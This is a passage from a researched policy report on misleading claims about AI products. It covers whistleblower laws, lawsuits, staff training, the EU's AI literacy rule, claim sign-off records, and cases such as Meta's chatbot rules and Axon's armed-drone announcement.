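| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
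| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders, among other offenses |

A product marketer in San Francisco might learn that a launch page says the company's monitoring has "never missed an escape" when it has missed three. SB 53's own protection wouldn't cover the marketer. But the claim probably violates both SB 53's ban and ordinary advertising law, so section 1102.5 should protect the marketer for reporting it to the attorney general or a manager.

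The gap remains when a danger involves no violation of the law. If the same marketer learned that a new model was alarmingly good at designing pathogens, and the company had said nothing false about it, California would protect a safety researcher who reported the danger but probably not the marketer. In New York, section 740 should protect both. None of the four laws reliably protects an employee who goes to a reporter instead of the authorities, though much of the evidence about OpenAI's economic research became public that way.

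### Do lawsuits make companies accurate or quiet?

Lawyers have used AI companies' own warnings as evidence against them. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control. The nonprofits use executives' warnings in the same way. These complaints could easily lead company lawyers to advise colleagues to stop writing about danger.

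Advising companies not to warn customers about risks would be shortsighted, at least for deception claims. California accuses OpenAI of misleading people by adding assurances that its safeguards worked, not by warning them. Without the assurances, the deception claim would be much weaker, and the warnings would have left customers better informed. Silence is also risky, because investigators may find internal messages showing that the company knew of a danger and hid it.

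The best evidence on how companies react to such lawsuits comes from research on disclosures to investors. In 2009 the accounting researchers Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk published a study of companies in 827 shareholder class actions over corporate disclosures. The companies disclosed less afterward, and the researchers found no sign that the information was better. Sued companies may differ from others, and a chatbot's customers aren't shareholders, but lawyers have much the same incentives in both kinds of lawsuit.

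A third possibility, suggested by Evolv's website, is that companies become vaguer. In 2023 the BBC noticed that the company had changed its promise of "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". The last version is easier to defend and no longer implies that every weapon will be caught, but it gives schools no information about how many will get through. Tesla, under pressure from regulators, made a more informative change when it added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", because the new name makes clear that drivers have to supervise the system.

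When a company says less about its product, the harm depends on what it leaves out. Customers lose nothing when it deletes an unsupported boast such as "no fire goes unseen", and the advertising improves even if nothing replaces the claim. But customers are worse off when lawyers also remove error rates, descriptions of failures and warnings. Consumer law does little to prevent this, because it forbids misleading statements and half-truths but seldom requires a company to volunteer facts.

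SB 53 and the RAISE Act require some disclosure, and California's good-faith exception gives a company a defense if it publishes an honest estimate with its reasons and the estimate proves wrong. But the two laws cover only the largest dangers and the largest developers, and much of the information they require is not made public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymized summary each year, beginning in 2027. A customer who wants to know whether a particular company lost control of a model will therefore still depend on that company's own account or on a lawsuit.

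## Safety training and sign-off for non-technical staff

A court can punish a misleading claim only after the public has seen it. A company that wants to catch one earlier has four main options: train its non-technical staff, have technical staff approve what non-technical staff write, include non-technical staff in product safety reviews, or give them a protected way to object. The options solve different problems, and a company can adopt any of them without the others.

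### Teaching staff how tests fail

Training helps when a writer overclaims without realizing it. The marketer who wrote the wildfire camera's launch brief had the test report but left out its false alarm rate. One worked example could have shown why a fire chief needed that number. A good course would require no programming and would cover false alarms, denominators, the difference between a test and ordinary use, and whom to ask when a result is unclear.

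The cost is modest. Four hours a year for 300 employees comes to 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, the industry's term for finding and fixing problems such as bias, privacy leaks and safety failures. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Designers and policy staff found generative models harder to understand than older AI systems. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review provides much stronger evidence that employees feel unprepared than that training would help.

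The review also has far more about engineers, designers and product managers than about marketing or press staff. One of the few studies to include them is *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), which interviewed 26 people from several departments, including marketing and sales.

Two small studies suggest that a course should include hands-on practice and stories of AI failures. Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, had 27 designers train a simple AI model and then present a design based on it. The designers still struggled to explain some concepts, but the practice gave them more common ground with engineers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tested stories about AI failures as teaching material. People who knew little about the subject seemed to learn much more from the stories than from the comparison material,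 and one said, "I didn't know this could happen." Three others, who got the comparison material and were used to mandatory reviews at work, mostly listed superficial harms. The groups were too small for statistics, but the result favors using cases like Evolv's scanners to teach staff, rather than a list of principles.

The best evidence that training changes conduct comes from finance. In 2010, a US qualifying exam for investment advisers shifted some of its content from rules and ethics to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place, and found that those who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct later. That is a large effect for an exam, but misconduct covers much more than misleading claims. The advisers also had to pass to qualify, while employees can click through most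 corporate courses without reading them.

Evidence from drug sales is less encouraging. France requires drug company representatives to hold a recognized qualification and strictly regulates what they tell doctors. Mintzes and colleagues asked family doctors in four cities to record what representatives told them. In Toulouse, representatives mentioned at least one harmful effect in 61 percent of promotions, compared with 39 percent in Sacramento and 34 percent in two Canadian cities. But representatives in every city mentioned serious harms in only 5 or 6 percent of promotions. The French requirements may have made representatives more willing to mention side effects, but not the serious ones, which are most likely to lose a sale.

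Training doesn't help when people already understand the product. Ring's founder knew how Search Party worked, and an engineer presented Palantir's TITAN video. Even a well-trained writer can be given only the favorable results from a test report, so a course is more useful if everyone who takes it also has the right to read the full results.

AI companies disclose little about how they train marketing and communications staff. Microsoft, which is more open than most, reported in 2024 that 99 percent of its employees had completed a responsible AI module in their annual conduct training. The completion rate doesn't measure whether the training made Microsoft's advertisements more accurate.

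### The EU's AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems to take some action on training. The original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems for them. *AI Literacy*, the European Commission's Q&A on the original duty, said that companies did not have to test employees, obtain certificates or set up a governance board, and that an internal record of the training was enough.

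In one of its examples, the Commission said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements should tell them about risks such as hallucination, meaning that a chatbot can make things up. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect an advertisement from the marketer's own mistakes. An employee could learn all about hallucination and still not know what to ask about a 94 percent detection rate. The Commission also said the duty covered anyone "directly dealing with an AI system", which might exclude a press officer who writes about a system but never uses it.

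The EU weakened companies' AI literacy duty in 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal to replace the duty with encouragement. The European Parliament wanted to keep a duty on AI providers and adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is a compromise. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, the EU made the change because strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones.

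The new wording of Article 4 took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. National authorities had been due to start enforcing the article about a week later, so the stricter version was never enforced and no one learned whether enforcement would improve training. A company can probably now comply even with a poor course. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and it could easily include one for people who write about AI products.

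### Working one claim through a sign-off record

Sign-off, meaning formal approval before publication, solves a different problem from training. An approver who checks the final wording against the original test can catch the kind of gradual changes that turned the wildfire camera's test result into a slogan.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers customers' messages for online shops. Its marketers want to advertise that the chatbot "resolves 90 percent of support requests". The number comes from the company's own dashboard, and an engineer asked only whether it was correct would say yes.

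In March, three shops received 6,250 requests. The software passed 1,250 of them, mostly refund disputes, to human staff. The chatbot answered the other 5,000 and closed 4,500 of them without human help, which is where the 90 percent figure comes from. But 900 of those customers wrote again within a week about the same problem, which leaves 3,600. An employee read a random sample of 200 of the 3,600 conversations and found that 30 of the customers had apparently given up. If the sample is typical, the chatbot solved the problem in about 3,060 cases, or 49 percent of all requests.

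The company could record all of this on half a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed claim | "Resolves 90 percent of support requests" |
| Test | All written requests to three online shops in March 2026, using version 4 of the software, with 200 conversations checked by hand |
| Denominator | All 6,250 requests, including the 1,250 that went straight to staff |
| Conditions | Messages in English, shops with up-to-date help pages, no phone calls |
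| Known failures | Cannot settle refund disputes, and sometimes gives the wrong deadline for returns |
| Owner | A named engineer for the numbers and a named marketer for the wording |
| Expiry date | September 30, 2026, or the release of version 5, if that comes first |
| Approved claim | "In a March test at three online shops, resolved about half of customer requests without staff" |

The denominator is the most valuable entry here because the company has to decide what the percentage is a percentage of. ShotSpotter's 97 percent figure would have been harder to approve as "accuracy" if someone had first had to write down which alerts ShotSpotter counted as correct.

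Engineers shouldn't approve the wording alone. They may have called a conversation "resolved" for years when they only meant that the software had closed it. A marketer or designer is more likely to notice that a shopkeeper will take "resolved" to mean the customer got an answer. Listing the known failures also takes both, since the engineer knows what goes wrong and the designer knows which mistakes would upset a customer.

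Naming an owner gives one person a reason to refuse a bad claim. It also records who approved the claim, which outsiders could only guess in most of the earlier cases. The expiry date is needed because AI products change faster than websites do. A claim about version 4 can become false, or understate what the product can do, on the day version 5 comes out.

The main drawback of sign-off is that it takes engineers' time. If a company publishes 60 new or revised claims a week and each takes 40 minutes to check, checking them takes 40 hours a week, which is a full-time job. Launches may also slip while marketers wait for an answer. A company could reduce the load by checking only numbers, comparisons with rivals, promises about safety and absolute words such as "never". It shouldn't exempt all slogans, because some make absolute claims, such as "no fire goes unseen".

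An overloaded approver will start to sign everything, especially if their manager is responsible for the launch date. Writers may learn that vague sentences get approved faster than precise ones. Approving written copy also does little to control what a chief executive improvises on stage.

### How drug companies and brokers approve claims

Drug companies have long reviewed promotional claims before release. In the United States, a committee of medical, legal and regulatory reviewers usually checks each claim against the study cited for it and against the drug's label, the approved description of its uses and risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't approve the material in advance, but companies must send the agency a copy when they first use it. Britain's industry code goes further and requires a doctor or pharmacist to certify the final version. Material still in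 use two years later must be certified again.

US brokerage firms follow Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them. If a firm sends a written message to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) must usually approve it first. The firm must keep a record of the principal's name, the approval date and the source of any statistics in a table or chart. For their first year, new firms must also file widely distributed advertisements with FINRA at least ten business days before using them.

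Rule 2210 also requires a firm's messages to be fair and balanced, and it bars the firm from moving information to a footnote if that would make a message harder to understand.

### Whether approval reduces misleading claims

No good study compares similar companies with and without an approval system. The closest evidence is a study by Faerber and Kreling of 168 television advertisements for drugs in the United States. They judged the most prominent claim to be false or potentially misleading in about six in ten advertisements for prescription drugs and eight in ten for nonprescription drugs. The FDA oversees prescription drug advertising, while the FTC oversees most nonprescription drug advertising under a looser, general test. Closer oversight may explain the gap, but the products also differ, and six in ten is still a high rate for an industry with so many reviewers.

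Violations are common in Britain too, despite the certificates. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari counted 536 cases between 2004 and 2012, more than one a week, in which the industry's own complaints body found that a company had broken the code. Misleading claims were the most common violation. The count shows that certification often fails, but its success rate is unknown because nobody outside the company sees the drafts that a certifier rejects.

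In January 2024, FINRA reported potential violations of Rule 2210 in about 70 percent of more than 500 messages about crypto assets that brokerage firms had sent to ordinary investors. FINRA had chosen crypto because it expected trouble there, so the figure is weak evidence about brokers' messages in general. It is still a useful warning for AI companies, which also sell a new product that many approvers would not fully understand.

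Approval can also miss misleading advertisements in which every fact is correct. Jain and Wu studied mutual funds that advertised in two US financial magazines. The funds had beaten their benchmarks before the advertisements ran but did not beat them afterward, and they still attracted much more money than similar funds. A principal who checked the past returns would have found nothing wrong with them, because the advertisements misled through the choice of which funds to advertise. AI companies can mislead in the same way when they choose which benchmark results to put on a launch page.

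The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. A reviewer of drug advertising can check a claim against an official label, and the pill stays the same. ChatGPT has no approved label, and its answers can change whenever OpenAI updates the model. Funds must calculate their advertised returns by a standard method, but an AI company can define "accuracy" or "resolved" however it likes. A principal who approves a misleading message can lose the right to work in the industry, while an AI company's approver risks at most losing their current job. FINRA also restricts predictions of investment performance, and predictions make up much of what AI executives say in public.

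These differences weaken the case for copying either system whole, but a company can still take the basic steps of recording the evidence, naming an approver and setting a review date without a regulator. AI companies may even need a review date more than drug companies do.

### A seat or a vote in safety review

By the time staff approve claims about a product, the company has usually decided what to build. A seat in the safety review would let non-technical staff comment earlier. Designers often know how customers misunderstand a product, and press staff hear complaints that never reach engineers. For *Designing Responsible AI*, Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed designers and responsible AI specialists in industry. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the results, designers turned what they had learned from people's use of language models into feedback that engineers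 could act on.

Including non-technical staff in sign-off discussions is of little use if they can't follow them. *AI LEGO* (2025) tested a tool meant to help with this, in which a developer lays out the technical plan in simple blocks and colleagues review it using checklists and simulated users. The study put 18 people into six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The teams identified more potential harms with the tool than with ordinary worksheets. The test was small and the teammates were strangers, but the result suggests that preparing non-technical staff matters as much as including them.

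Frontier labs seldom disclose whether non-technical staff sit on their internal safety groups. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the company's leaders appoint the internal group that advises them on risk, but the framework doesn't list the members or their departments. OpenAI did name the four members of its board's safety committee in September 2024: a professor of machine learning, the head of a technology company, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer. Only the professor was an AI researcher, so OpenAI evidently didn't think everyone who oversees safety had to be one. However, all four were outside directors rather than employees who write launch pages.

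Adding departments to a review takes time and can make the review worse. Communications staff may argue for whatever looks best, as Google's public relations reviewers could when they took part in decisions about research. At Ring, a press officer who foresaw the backlash might have recommended cutting the blue rings, which showed viewers the scale of the search.

Meta's chatbot rules show that approval by several departments does not guarantee a good decision. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' reprint of the Reuters article, the rules allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They also allowed false information about a living person if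 the chatbot added a disclaimer. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It is unclear from the article why so many approvers missed them. They may have signed a long document without reading every example, or each department may have assumed that another had checked the worst parts. Meta's approvers included people from outside engineering, but this did not prevent the failure. Making one named person responsible for the section on children might have helped more than adding another department's signature.

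### Axon's drone announcement

In May 2022, the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where doing so might save them from firing a gun. The members knew their vote was advisory, so they had also worked out safeguards in case the company went ahead.

On June 2, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places. The plan included cameras that would stream live video and AI that would watch for attacks. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* says the board had never evaluated this use. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as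 its operating principles required.

Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that many of them thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, later left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing research.

Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to the public debate about school safety, according to PBS. His defense has some merit, since a company that plans to put armed drones in schools should tell the public early. But Friedman pointed out, in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that by Axon's best estimate the product was a couple of years away, so there had been time to ask the board first.

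The board's members credited it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. But the board could influence Axon's products but not its announcements. It voted on a narrow trial, and Axon then announced something else. A rule against announcing a new use of a product before the safety reviewers have seen it would fix this, but only if the rule applied to the chief executive.

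Giving the board a binding vote would have stopped the trial, though perhaps not the announcement. But outsiders who can block a product don't bear the consequences of being too cautious, and a company can respond by choosing more agreeable members. For public claims, it may be enough to let one qualified person hold back a sentence until someone answers their question.

### A protected way to object

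The first three options depend on the people in charge listening. An objection channel is for when they don't, and it is the only one of the four that can work against an executive.

Meta's staff objected to romantic chatbots, according to internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes the head of child safety policy, who wrote in January 2024 that letting adults create underage romantic characters was not "advisable or defensible". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether sexual conversations with teenagers were "really what we want these products to be known for". Clegg worked in public policy, not engineering, and he clearly foresaw the danger, including the public backlash that followed.

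The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overruled the safety staff. Meta says the state selected documents to create a false picture. None of the messages in the filing came from Zuckerberg. One employee wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, while another wrote that he wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companion chatbots until it could build a new version. Two months later, a jury in the same case ordered the company to pay $375 million. The state had accused Meta of misleading people about the safety of its platforms and designing them in ways that harmed children (Fortune (2026)).

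Writing down an objection didn't change Meta's policy in time, as far as the public record shows, but it left evidence of who knew what. A company that expects investigators to read its messages some day has a reason to answer objections properly, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.

There is some evidence that internal reporting helps companies. Stubben and Welch studied the reporting hotlines of several hundred US companies and found that companies whose employees used the hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals. Still, the result contradicts the common fear that many complaints are a sign of a bad company.

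AI companies have begun to set up channels for staff to raise concerns, though mostly for purposes other than disputes over wording. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report violations of the policy anonymously. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A copywriter who thinks the word "safe" is too strong for a launch page might not realize they can use either channel, and a whistleblower hotline is poorly suited to a disagreement over one word. SB 53's whistleblower rules leave out most marketing and communications staff, so the copywriter's legal protection is patchy.

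A lighter version could work inside the sign-off record. Anyone who worked on a claim could mark it as disputed and briefly explain why. The claim would then be held for up to two working days while someone senior either changed it or overruled the objection in writing under their own name. The employee's manager could not count the objection against them. In the chatbot example, a support worker who knew that customers often gave up could have stopped the 90 percent claim without accusing anyone of fraud.

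Such a channel would attract some trivial complaints, and rivals within a company could use it to delay each other's launches. The bigger danger is that nobody would use it. An employee with shares that are about to become very valuable, or a visa that depends on the job, may not trust a promise of protection, and anonymity is hard to keep in a team of five. The company could publish the number of objections each year and how many led to a change. At a company with hundreds of marketers, a report of no objections would be more worrying than a report of a hundred.

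Axon's board members had more leverage, because they could resign in public and still keep their main jobs. Axon ignored their advice, then halted its drone plan only days later as they resigned. But it continued to promote armed drones at its own conference, and later bought a company that makes drones for the military.
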